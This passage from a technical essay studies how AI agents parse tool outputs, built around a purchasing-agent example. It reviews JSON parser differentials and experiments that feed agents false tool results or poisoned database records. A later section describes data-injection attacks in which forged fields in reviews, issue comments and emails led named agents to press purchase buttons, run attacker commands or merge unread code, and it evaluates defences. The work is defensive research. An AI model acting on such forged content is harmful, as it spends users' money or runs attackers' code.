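In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) blamed much of the insecurity of networked software on hand-written input checks that follow no grammar. A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language. Building on this argument, Momot, Bratus and colleagues recommended in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* that developers define acceptable input with a grammar that is as simple as possible. A dedicated parser should then check the whole input, and reject it if it doesn't conform, before any other code uses it.

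For English prices with two decimals, the grammar fits into one regular expression:

`[0-9]{1,3}(,[0-9]{3})*\.[0-9]{2}`

The pattern requires one to three digits, then any number of groups of a comma and three digits, then a point and two digits. If `parse_price` compared all of C's text, "1.250,00", with this pattern, the match would fail and the company would get an error. But most programming languages can also search for a pattern anywhere in a text. That search would find "1.25" at the start of C's price, and the agent would again pay the wrong supplier.

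Checking the whole input before acting on it also prevents half-finished work. Suppose a model's reply requests two calls, one to pay C's invoice and one to cancel an earlier order, but breaks off in the middle of the second. An orchestrator that runs each call immediately after reading it will pay C before detecting that the reply is malformed. Momot and colleagues call this mixing of checks and processing "shotgun parsing".

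The evidence comes from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Of the 47 vulnerabilities that received a public identifier between January 2015 and June 2016, the researchers estimated that a design without seven bad input-handling habits would have prevented 35. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The estimate is plausible but uncertain, because the people who listed the bad habits also classified the vulnerabilities, and they already knew how each fault had turned out. OpenSSL is also not typical of the code around an agent.

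### What theory can prove about two parsers

A message often passes through several parsers, and a parser differential occurs when two of them read the same input as different values. Sassaman and colleagues argue that a system made of components is secure only if they all interpret their messages the same way. Whether anyone can check this depends on the complexity of the message language.

A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a regular language, such as the English prices above. Context-free languages allow nesting to any depth, like brackets within brackets. Recognising them requires a stack, which is a memory that gives access only to its latest entry. A context-free language is deterministic if a machine with a stack can recognise it without guessing which rule applies. A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

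| Question about two grammars | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Any context-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they accept the same strings? | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Does one accept everything the other accepts? | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Momot and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep formats within the deterministic context-free class. They say JSON, the text format that most web APIs use, can stay within this class if the parts of a message don't depend on one another in complicated ways.

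These results are more limited than they seem. Undecidability rules out a single algorithm for all pairs of grammars, but it doesn't rule out proving that two particular parsers agree, or finding most of their disagreements by testing. Sassaman and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they write that no "80/20" engineering approximation is possible for such problems. They are also wrong that every unambiguous context-free grammar is deterministic. Even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but no deterministic stack machine recognises them. So a format with no ambiguity may still be outside the class for which the equivalence result holds.

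Grammar equivalence is decidable for deterministic languages, but Momot and colleagues concede that the known procedure is hardly practical for software developers. It also compares grammars, whereas a hand-written parser is a program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. They recommend generating parsers from the grammar. In an agent, it is often even simpler to parse each message once and pass the result to every later stage.

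For everyday formats, the biggest gap in these theorems is that they cover which strings a parser accepts, but not which values it returns. Two JSON parsers can accept the same texts and still return different prices for the same item.

### Small JSON messages with two readings

A JSON object is a list of names and values between braces. *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, a survey of 49 parsers by the security firm Bishop Fox, found at least one parser with potentially risky behaviour in every language it covered. The parsers that come with a language tended to follow the JSON standard most closely, but developers often replace them with faster ones.

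| Problem | Text | One parser returns | Another returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | `{"total": 940, "total": 1250}` | 940 | 1250 |
| Letter case | `{"total": 940, "Total": 1250}` | 940 | 1250 |
| Large integer | `{"invoice": 9007199254740993}` | 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992 |
| Huge number | `{"price": 1.0e4096}` | Infinity | 0 |
| Not a number | `{"price": NaN}` | An error | NaN |
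| Truncated text | `{"total": 12` | An error | 12 |

Repeated names can defeat a check that would otherwise work. Suppose the company adopts the earlier rule that an invoice may not exceed the quote. C quotes 940, and its invoice contains the text in the table's first row. A checker that keeps the first value compares 940 with 940 and approves the invoice. The payment tool keeps the last value and pays 1,250.

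Bishop Fox built a small web shop with the same weakness. One service checked an order using a parser that keeps the last value of a repeated key, then forwarded the original text to a payment service whose parser keeps the first. The shop shipped goods worth $700 and charged $300. Seven of the 49 parsers keep the first value. Schema validation doesn't catch this, because it examines the parsed object, which has already lost one of the two values.

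The best repair is for the checker to pass on the value it checked instead of the original text. Writing the object out again as JSON usually works too, but at least one C++ library in the survey wrote back both copies of a repeated name. Another option is to reject repeated names. Python's standard parser can pass every name-value pair to a function the developer supplies, as *Handling duplicate keys in JSON* describes, and that function can raise an error when a name repeats.

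A JSON grammar that rejects repeated names in an object is no longer context-free. Any string can be a name, so the parser has to check each new name against all the earlier ones, and a single stack can't do that. If a schema fixes the permitted names, the parser can track which ones it has seen in fixed memory. For an invoice with three permitted fields, there are only eight possible combinations of fields already seen.

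A difference in letter case has the same effect as a repeated name and is harder to notice. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), Go's standard JSON parser treats "total" and "Total" as the same name and keeps whichever comes last, although it is documented as preferring the exact match. The default parsers for JavaScript, Python, Rust, Ruby and Java distinguish the two names, so a check written in those languages would find no repetition. The second version of Go's parser compares names exactly and rejects repeated ones. For the first version, Trail of Bits offers a wrapper that parses every message twice and catches names that differ only in case, but it misses exact repeats.

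Programs can misread large integers because many of them store every number in double precision, a format with 53 binary digits. All whole numbers up to 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, fit exactly. Just above that, only every second one does, and the rest get rounded. If an invoice number is one higher than 2⁵³, such a program requests payment of the invoice numbered 2⁵³, which may be a different bill. RFC 8259, the internet standard for JSON, describes only integers up to 2⁵³ − 1 as ones that programs will agree on exactly. A receiver that reads 2⁵³ can't tell whether the sender wrote that number or the next one. RFC 7493, a stricter profile of JSON, forbids repeated names and recommends sending larger integers as strings.

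NaN ("not a number") is the value a computer returns for zero divided by zero. The standard excludes it, but many parsers accept it. Checking whether NaN is smaller or larger than a number always returns "false". A rule that rejects quotes below 100 or above 1,500 therefore lets NaN through, while a rule that accepts only quotes of at least 100 and at most 1,500 stops it. In Python, the minimum of NaN, 980 and 1,040 is NaN, but the minimum of 980, 1,040 and NaN is 980, so the choice of supplier would depend on the order of the quotes.

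Truncation is easier to catch in a JSON object than in a bare number, because an object without its closing brace isn't valid JSON. If a tool returns just `1250` and the connection fails after two characters, `12` looks like a complete answer.

In an agent, the model also reads the data. If the orchestrator gives it the raw JSON, the model receives both totals, and no grammar determines which one it will use.

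### Repairing damaged messages

Models also write JSON when they request a tool or fill in a form that a developer has specified. They sometimes add an extra comma, omit a quotation mark, or stop early when they reach a length limit. Some developers handle this with a repair parser, which alters malformed text until it is valid.

| Damaged text | Possible repair | What the writer may have meant |
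|---|---|---|
| `{"supplier": "A", "price": 980,}` | Delete the last comma | 980 |
| `{"supplier": "C", "price": 12` | Add a brace | Any price that begins with 12, such as 1,250 |
| `{"supplier": "C", "goods": 950,` | Replace the comma with a brace | 950 for the goods, then 300 for freight |
| `{"supplier": "C", "price": 1,250}` | Keep the 1 and drop the rest | 1,250 |

A repair is safe if every original message that could have produced the damaged one would lead the agent to the same action. Deleting A's stray comma is safe. Closing the object after 12 is unsafe, and so is closing it after 1250, because the next character might have been another zero. Numbers in JSON have no closing mark like the quotation mark that ends a string, so only the character after a number shows that it is complete. In the third row, the comma shows that 950 is complete, but it also suggests that another field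 was coming. The repaired message recreates the freight error from the first purchase, even though every value in it is correct.

Momot and colleagues oppose such guesses. They want parsers to reject a text that lacks its end marker rather than supply one, and they warn that attackers like to write malformed input that becomes harmful only after a parser corrects it. If developers must support a sender that keeps making the same error, they should add the error to the grammar so that every parser built from it handles the error the same way. Stray commas are a reasonable candidate for this.

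For most agents, it is better for the orchestrator to return an error than to guess. The model can then write its request again, which takes a few seconds and costs a little money. A repair parser makes more sense for a draft that a person will read before anyone acts on it.

### Tolerant and strict parsers

The case for tolerance is much older than JSON. In his specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, Jon Postel advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". This advice helped programs work together even when their programmers had read the specification differently. Tolerance also lets a provider add a field to its messages without breaking every customer's software.

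Sassaman and colleagues object that the robustness principle sacrifices consistent parsing, and therefore security. Thomson and Schinazi argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, Internet Architecture Board, 2023) that applying the principle too broadly is hazardous. They recommend active maintenance, in which people keep correcting both the specification and the programs so that ambiguity shrinks over time.

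The history of repeated names in JSON shows how a loose rule becomes harder to fix over time. An early JSON specification said only that names "should" be unique, while the JavaScript standard told parsers to overwrite earlier values with later ones, as *JSON Lesson* (2013) points out. When O'Keefe (2011), in *JSON*, asked the specification's author, Douglas Crockford, about the wording, he replied that it should have said "must". By then many libraries accepted repeated names. In 2013, people drafting a standard for signed JSON messages argued about how to handle them. In the mailing-list thread *#27*, James Manger proposed letting parsers either reject repeated names or keep the last value, since most libraries that accepted them already kept the last. RFC 8259 still allows repeated names but says that software receiving them behaves unpredictably. Bishop Fox suspects that its drafters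 did not want to break existing parsers.

Strict parsing can also cause problems for the purchasing agent. The regular expression for English prices requires two decimals. If supplier A writes its price as "980", a strict parser rejects the cheapest offer, and the company pays B 1,040 euros, 60 more than necessary. If the three quotes arrive in one document and the parser rejects the whole document for any error, C can block every purchase by sending a malformed price. New fields are harder to handle. A parser that rejects unknown fields stops working when C adds one, but a parser that ignores them may miss a surcharge.

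A parser can also report an error too late to prevent the action. If the reply from `pay_invoice` is malformed, the bank may already have sent the money. An orchestrator that reports "payment failed" may prompt the agent to try again. The single-payment capability would block the second attempt here, but an agent with broader permissions could pay twice. The orchestrator should report that the outcome is unknown.

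Strict parsing is still the better choice for data that a payment depends on, because a reported failure can be corrected before any money moves, while a wrong number often can't. The agent has to be able to see the failure, though. If it receives "No readable quote from A", it knows to ask again, but if the list silently omits A, it chooses B. Tolerant parsing does little harm for a product description that nobody acts on.

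### A typed price

A strict check is of little use if later code still uses the original text. If a validator returns only yes or no, the next function has to interpret the text again and may do so differently. The alternative, which programmers call "parse, don't validate", is for the check to return a value of a new type that can be created only if the check succeeds.

For the purchase, the two central functions would have these types:

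`parse_price : Text -> Price or Error`

`cheapest : List of Price -> Price`

A `Price` holds a whole number of cents and a currency, and only `parse_price` can create one. If a programmer passes text or a plain number to `cheapest`, the compiler rejects the program.

`parse_price` also needs a better grammar. It can keep the English pattern, add the continental one, which swaps the point and comma, and accept one to three digits without a separator. English prices end in a point and two digits, continental prices end in a comma and two digits, and the short form contains neither mark, so no text matches more than one pattern. The parser can then read all three suppliers' prices without guessing. It turns "1.250,00" into 125,000 cents, so A wins with 980 euros and the company avoids overpaying by 270 euros. The parser should return an error for "1.250", which matches no pattern, because it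 could mean either 1.25 or 1,250.

Types can also expose omissions. If a `Quote` must contain both a goods price and a freight charge, a helper that reads only the price can't produce a `Quote`. This protection ends when the orchestrator turns the values back into text for the model, which can then confuse one number with another.

### What a verified parser proves

A parser's code may contain mistakes even if its grammar is good. Sassaman and colleagues write that a correct parser should be sound (it accepts only strings in its language), complete (it accepts all of them) and terminating (it eventually stops on every input). They noted in 2011 that researchers had already built parser generators with proofs of correctness. EverParse, a later generator from Microsoft Research, turns a description of a message format into parsing code, with machine-checked proofs that the code never reads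 memory outside the message and accepts exactly what the description allows.

A correctness proof shows that code matches its description, but the description may be wrong. If the description defined a price as the text left after deleting commas, a verified `parse_price` would turn "1.250,00" into 1.25.

The description may also be right but the price false, for example if C quotes 940 euros and then invoices 1,250. Momot and colleagues don't expect programs to assume data is true once a parser has accepted it. They mention signatures as another check, but a signature would only confirm that the 940-euro quote came from C.

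## Experiments in which tools return false results

The purchasing company's loss from a false value depends on π, the rule the agent uses to turn a value into an action. Researchers estimate π by giving agents false results and recording what they do. If agents usually noticed wrong values, the company could worry less about `parse_price`.

In *Tools Fail* (2024), an early test of this kind, Sun, Min and colleagues gave models a deliberately faulty calculator and faulty tools for a planning task. They called a tool error "silent" when the output is wrong but there is no error message. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a review of this research, the models often accepted the wrong outputs, and a short warning in the prompt improved detection. But a calculator is an easy case because a model can estimate 37 × 48 well enough to see that 177.6 must be wrong, while it can't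 work out what supplier C charges.

Errors that come with a message are easier to handle. The same review describes PALADIN, which trained agents on failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. In ToolMaze, a test the review also covers, agents recovered least often when a tool failed without reporting an error.

### False results over a correct table

Tao and Yin's benchmark, ToxicBench, consists of small data-analysis tasks. An agent gets one or more tables and a question, such as which store had the highest revenue. A proxy lets the agent's tool run normally, then changes the output before the agent reads it. It may multiply a total by some factor, attach the highest figure to the wrong store, swap a treatment group with its control group, or supply an outdated description of a column. The tables stay intact, so the agent can usually find the right answer by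 going back to the rows. A script did so in all 119 tasks where the proxy delivered a valid false answer.

The main evaluation ran 118 tasks on a GPT model with three agent frameworks (ready-made orchestrators). Each task ran once with true results and once with the proxy active.

| Framework | Success, true results | Success, proxy active | Runs in which the proxy changed a result | Share of those that adopted the false answer blindly |
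|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% | 27% |

"Blindly" means that the agent neither remarked on a problem nor gathered fresh evidence. The success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, which understates the effect of a false result because in many runs the agent never made a call that the proxy could change. If those runs succeeded as often as the ones with true results, a false result lowered the success rate by about 37 points in LangGraph, 53 in smolagents and 30 in AutoGen.

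Tao and Yin also compared three models on a smaller set of 58 tasks, averaging each model's results over the three frameworks. When tools returned false results, success on numerical tasks fell from 99% to 49% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 99% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 86% to 53% for Qwen3.6-35B. The framework mattered about as much as the model. With false results, GPT-5.4-mini solved 32% of the numerical tasks in LangGraph and 62% in smolagents, so a company can't assume that a model's published score will hold in its own orchestrator.

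Agents' success also depended on how the proxy falsified the result. Averaged over all models and frameworks, they solved 50% of tasks when the proxy scaled a total, 59% when it moved a correct amount to the wrong label, and 96% when it swapped the meanings of two columns. Checking whether an amount is plausible cannot catch the wrong-label error.

Tao and Yin's proxy had parsing faults. An audit of 3,319 recorded changes flagged 204, mostly because the proxy had altered the wrong number, and in 73 cases it had altered only part of a number. Leaving out the flagged changes slightly raises the rates of blind adoption, so these faults don't explain the main result.

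### False records in a large database

In ToxicBench the agent could have looked at the rows, but often an agent can see the facts only through a tool. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on agents in that position, using a company's database of its own source code, which agents query through MCP. The database has about 42 million entries for functions, packages and other parts of the code, with links showing, for example, which function calls which.

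The researchers added three linked entries: a function that receives a user's request, one that cleans the input and one that queries a database. The cleaning function doesn't exist in the company's code. Before the change, an agent found no path linking such functions and answered that it couldn't confirm that the input was cleaned. Afterwards, it traced the invented path and concluded that the risk of SQL injection, an attack in which a user's text runs as a database command, "appears to be mitigated".

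To measure how often this happens, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool that returned the three false records whatever the model asked for. Each model had 30 trials. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. The raters first classified six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies as mixed, but later counted them as acceptance because the model still concluded that the risk was under control. Under the original classification, the models accepted the claim in 263 of 269 replies, and Sonnet's rate was 80%. A repeat with a live database gave consistent results. In another scenario, the tool listed an invented version 99.0.1 of a package as the latest, and the models accepted it in all 270 trials.

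These trials asked the model directly whether SQL injection was mitigated, told it to check the database and required a yes or no. With an open request to analyse the function's security, acceptance of the false records fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues defend the direct question as the most common kind in practice, but they cite no usage data. They also report that the open question mostly produced hedged analysis, which is different from detecting the false records.

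The more relevant figure depends on the agent's job. An agent that writes a report for a person can hedge, so the lower figures may be closer to its behaviour. The purchasing agent has to name one supplier, so its task is more like the yes-or-no question. Still, the direct test almost forces a yes. A careful person with one source, no reason to suspect it and two permitted answers would probably say yes as well. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no comparison with human analysts.

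The models were more likely to accept content that looked plausible. In tests on three of them, none accepted an entry with a suspicious name, and 15 to 32% of replies accepted one with a sensible name but an oddity such as the wrong file extension. Acceptance reached 100% when the entry was named correctly and referred to a security standard. Models also mostly refused to recommend code with obvious security holes, even when the database presented it as the company's usual practice. This suggests that the purchasing agent might question a price of 1.25 next to 980 and 1,040, but is very unlikely to question the 950 in the freight example.

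### The channel through which the data arrives

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that developers can get the wrong result if they test a model by pasting false records into an ordinary message to avoid setting up a tool. GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim in all 30 trials when the records came in the user's message and accepted it in all 30 when the same records came from a tool. The acceptance rate also rose from 0% to 100% for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The channel made almost no difference for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

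In a further experiment, the tool channel sometimes lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's trust in the records, so models do not always trust tools more than messages. The researchers varied four features of the delivery, giving 16 combinations with ten trials each. Acceptance was 100% in 13 combinations. The other three, at 90%, 70% and 40%, all delivered the records as plain text in a tool message. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute 62.9% of the variance to the combination of tool channel and JSON format. Recalculating this share from their 16 published rates gives 15.7%, apparently because they made every interaction four times too large. The experiment shows that format matters, but the reason is still unknown.

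### How text conversion lets outsiders forge fields

The model may receive false information even if the database is correct and the tool works. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace this to the step that turns structured results into text.

Suppose a tool fetches an email. The mail service fills in the sender's address, and whoever wrote the email controls the body. The orchestrator holds these as separate fields, but it must combine them into one text for the model, using quotation marks, braces or tags to mark where each field begins and ends. A parser would treat everything inside the body field as part of the body, but the model infers the structure from how the text looks. If the body imitates the layout of another email record, the model may treat that text as a second email from a different sender.

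Programmers normally prevent such confusion by escaping, which means marking any quotation mark inside a field so that a parser doesn't treat it as the end of the field. This protects the parser but not the model. Choi and colleagues found that models often treated escaped marks as real boundaries, and even marks that the format doesn't use. The parser and the model can therefore interpret the same text differently, which is called a parser differential, and the model has no fixed grammar that anyone could correct.

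In the purchase, C could use its product description to imitate revised quotes from A and B, both above 1,300 euros. `parse_price` would read all three real prices correctly, and the description would pass the schema check because the schema expects text there. The orchestrator would hold a true result, but the model might interpret it as five quotes and choose C. A filter that searches for instructions would miss the description because it contains none.

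Choi and colleagues demonstrated such forgeries on products that people use:

| Agents | What the attacker wrote | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | A product review that imitated a button on the page | Pressed the purchase button while summarising reviews |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A comment on a software problem that imitated one by the project's maintainer | Ran the attacker's command as the maintainer's fix |
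| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A description of a proposed code change that imitated the record of a finished tool call | Merged the change without reading the real code |
| ChatGPT, Claude | An email that imitated a second email | Named the wrong sender |

The attack on web pages failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element on a page a random identifier. The other web agents number the elements in order, so an attacker can predict which number the purchase button will have.

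Several of these agents asked the user for approval first, but their requests repeated the model's mistake. One asked for permission to install a package "as suggested by maintainer". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

These demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often. To measure that, Choi and colleagues gave six models 157 short tasks, such as naming the author of a comment. The forgery succeeded in 31 to 43% of the attacks on JSON data and 33 to 100% of those on web pages. Complete forged records succeeded much more often than those with missing parts.

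### Defences against forged fields

Choi and colleagues then tested existing defences on AgentDojo, using 108 forgeries and the benchmark's 935 ordinary prompt injections against an agent that used GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, 49.1% of the forgeries succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the injections. OpenAI has apparently trained this model well to ignore planted instructions, but that training doesn't help it tell a real field from an imitation.

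| Defence | What it does | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Searches incoming data for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has another model judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes the plan before the agent reads any data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to every genuine field name | 28.7% |
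| CaMeL, no policies | Has a separate model read the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Applies rules to the arguments of tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks values that untrusted data influenced indirectly | 0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck flagged 14, but gave the forged data as the reason for only one. It checks whether the agent is doing what the user wanted, and an agent that pays the apparently cheapest supplier is doing that. Capability systems also permit the payment, because the agent uses only permissions it holds.

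A bug weakened the normal version of CaMeL. Choi and colleagues found that its code lost the provenance label whenever the separate model extracted a value from a tool result, so untrusted values passed the policy check as if they were trusted. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The strict version stopped every forgery but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the agent without a defence. Few companies would accept that completion rate for general office work, though some might for payments.

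Random field names had little effect on ordinary work, since the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks. In the short tasks on JSON data, they reduced the success rate of forgeries to between 0 and 3%. They were less effective in the agent tests because many attacks there added a false item to a list. An agent that totals a list of transactions may include the false one without looking at its field names.

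Removing suspicious characters from outside text also stopped nearly all forgeries in JSON, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. The filter damaged web addresses and file paths, which contain the same characters.

A measure that takes less work would suit the purchase. The orchestrator already holds three correct prices as numbers, so ordinary code can pick the lowest-priced product and pass only that one to the model. The product descriptions then can't affect the comparison. This works only for decisions whose rules someone can write down in advance.

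### A second look at the same source

A natural response to false tool results is to have the agent check its work. Tao and Yin compared four ways of running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks, with the proxy changing only the first suitable result in each run.

| Method | Success with false results | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
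| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same check, with a list of things to look for in both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

Repeating the task worked best, probably because the proxy had already made its one change, so the second attempt could read true data. In practice, repeating a task would help with a brief fault, such as an outdated cache that answers one request, but not with `parse_price`, which turns "1.250,00" into 1.25 every time.

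The table also probably understates how well explicit checking works. On a sample of 20 tasks, the automatic scorer gave the plain check 80%, while two human annotators judged all 20 answers correct. The ranking is weak evidence for choosing between these methods.

A more careful experiment isolated the effect of the evidence. It used 24 questions about public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The model first received a false result and gave a false answer. It then either started again or reviewed its earlier work. In both cases, it received a new result for the same query.

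| Fresh result | Correct after starting again | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|
| True | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| False in the same way | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

When the proxy falsified a result such as an average, the model could still have requested the sum and the count, or read the rows. The instructions also warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate. But in the 96 runs with a false fresh result, the model never successfully used another way to get the correct answer. The experiment tested only one fairly small model, limited to six requests, and stronger models may look further. It is still the clearest evidence that checking again helps only if the new data is accurate.

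In the first stage of this experiment, each result contained the answer three times, once as a number and twice as text. The model answered 20 of 24 questions correctly when the proxy changed only the number, and none when it changed all three. Similarly, if `get_quote` returned C's original "1.250,00" next to the parsed 1.25, the agent might notice the conflict. The tool should return the original in a short field with strict limits on length and characters, because free text from C would make forged records possible again.

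Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the proxy could corrupt later results too, each with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of these trials, the agent gathered fresh evidence and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned corrupted data. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered result, but only one of those results clearly contained the right answer, so the agents seldom ignored good evidence.

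When the probability of a false result was 100%, the scorer found no blind adoption in any combination of method and task type, and agents gathered fresh evidence in at least 90% of the runs where they received a false result. But in 3 to 38% of those runs, they adopted the false answer even after a check. A company that measured only how often its agent checks results would miss these errors.

Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sell Me This Stock*, gave financial agents manipulated tool data. According to Tao and Yin's summary, recommendations did not necessarily improve even when the agents verified their own work or detected the contamination. This is especially worrying for trading agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) assessed fifteen published trading systems and found none that validated its data from end to end, though it rated their designs and did not test them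 with false results.

### A second source that can disagree

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tried several ways of making models doubt the database. Their system prompts told the model to verify every tool response independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised, but had no measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and then accepted the false records. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that a short warning helps, because a model that doubts a calculator can do the sum itself, while a model with a single tool and no other source has no way to check what the tool returns.

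Asking the model afterwards to review its answer critically prompted doubts in most trials, but did not help distinguish false records from true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised doubts in 100% of trials with false records, GPT-5-mini in 96.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3%, and each model's rate was exactly the same with true records.

A more specific question worked better. When the researchers asked whether an attacker could have planted the cleaning function, the three models withdrew their conclusion in 97 to 100% of trials with a real tool. But the user must already suspect the right entry to ask this. The researchers measured false alarms only for the general question, so the specific one may also make models doubt true records.

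The most promising measure was giving the agent a second tool, which searched the actual source code and found no cleaning function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer accepted the false claim outright in any of their 10 trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in 2 of 8 (25%). Most replies pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. However, four of Sonnet's ten replies were mixed. In the main test, the researchers counted mixed replies as acceptance if they agreed with the false claim, and by that rule Sonnet's rate could be as high as 40%. All these percentages are rough because there were so few trials.

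The second source also had to contradict the first explicitly. In an earlier trial, the agent could consult the company's list of work items, which didn't mention the cleaning function. The agent kept its conclusion, explaining that not every code change appears in such a list.

The invoice is the useful second source for the purchasing agent. The table shows which checks would expose each fault if run before payment.

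| Fault | Call `get_quote` again | Read C's text with a second parser | Compare C's quote with its invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cache returns an old price of 940 once | Yes | No | Yes |
| `parse_price` turns "1.250,00" into 1.25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C quotes 940 and invoices 1,250 | No | No | Yes |
| C's description imitates quotes from A and B | No | No | No |

A second parser helps only if its programmer didn't make the same assumption about commas. In the last row, C's quote and invoice agree because both are genuine. The false prices are the ones the model received for A and B, so checking C alone doesn't reveal the error.

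Other defences protect the database itself. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend giving agents read-only access, since the agents in their system connected through a shared account that could also write. This blocks the route the researchers used, whatever model the company runs, but false records can still enter through the software that fills the database. The researchers also tried showing the model an earlier copy of the data, which exposed a newly added function. But when an attacker had changed the properties of an existing function to make it look safe, 97 to 100% of replies accepted the change as a normal update.

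### From test cases to deployed agents

ToxicBench's numerical tables have 4 to 12 rows and its other tables have 3 to 6, so an agent can reread one in a single call. A company's sales database may have millions of rows and charge for every query, so checking is easier in the benchmark than in many real jobs. But a deployed agent may have several independent systems to consult, while every check in ToxicBench goes back to the same files, so the benchmark can't measure how well agents use a second source. The cross-checking test in *Oracle Poisoning* does measure this, but only with one clear contradiction; two noisy sources that partly disagree would be harder to resolve.

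All three studies also use false results that change the answer, and they report what happens after an agent receives one. They don't estimate how often tools return false results in ordinary use, or how often an attacker gets the chance to write to a database. Many natural errors would be harmless. If `parse_price` read A's price as 908 instead of 980, the agent would still pay the right supplier the right amount.

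*Outcome Monitors* (2026) uses more realistic faults, taken from incidents in production systems. Agents completed about two thirds of the tasks despite these faults. Where the researchers could trace a corrupted value, it spread to later steps in roughly one in five runs, and about two thirds of the runs in which it spread still passed the benchmark's test. A run can therefore count as a success even though the agent has stored false data or sent it somewhere else. The study also tested an automatic detector, which caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. This is a practical reason for tools to return numbers and dates in separate fields where they can.

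A company can get better evidence about its own agent by copying Tao and Yin's design. It could put a proxy behind `get_quote`, replace C's price with 1.25, 950 or 940, and disable the real payment. The proxy should return the false price on every call, because an agent that got the true price on a second call would look safer than it is. The company should also include runs with true prices, to see whether a new warning or check makes the agent distrust those too.

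Thirty trials per price would be a reasonable start. If the agent paid C in all 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 88% to 100%, precise enough to justify repairing the helper. If it never paid C, the true rate could still be as high as 12%, and at that rate an agent that buys goods every day would soon make the mistake.

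## Studies of faults in published agent and tool code

A company can feed its own agent false prices to see how it responds, but this test doesn't show how often published tools contain faults that produce such values. Researchers have looked for faults in published code by reading bug reports and by searching or running the code.

A study's results depend on whether it traces the model's replies to the orchestrator, the arguments passed to a tool, or the responses that come back from outside, such as C's quote. The studies below mostly cover replies and arguments, whereas the purchasing company lost its 270 euros through a response.

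### Bugs that depend on the model's reply

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied agent-reactive bugs, which appear only when the model gives a particular reply and the orchestrator handles it badly. They collected 32,373 issues, public threads in which users describe faults and developers discuss repairs, from the code-hosting site GitHub. The issues came from the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. After the researchers filtered out questions, installation problems and issues with little discussion, two of them read the remaining 3,037 issues and found 255 agent-reactive bugs.

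The most common symptom, seen in 108 of the 255 bugs, was a silent error, where the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without warning. Another 71 bugs crashed the session or left it unusable, 34 displayed an error message instead of an answer, 33 made the agent repeat a failing action, and 9 made it hang.

In 49 bugs (19%), the model's reply did not match the format the orchestrator's parser expected. One LangChain parser looked for labels such as "Action:" and "Action Input:", but a user had connected a model that answered in ordinary conversation. The symptoms differed between projects.

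| Project | Format conflicts | Crash | Silent error | Error message shown | Repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 23 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CrewAI | 16 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Codex | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

LangChain's parsers usually raise an exception when they can't read a reply, so most of its conflicts ended in a crash. Half of CrewAI's conflicts produced a wrong result without warning. This supports using strict parsers, since a crash is hard to overlook. But the four projects can't be ranked fairly on these results, because their users connect different models and may report different things.

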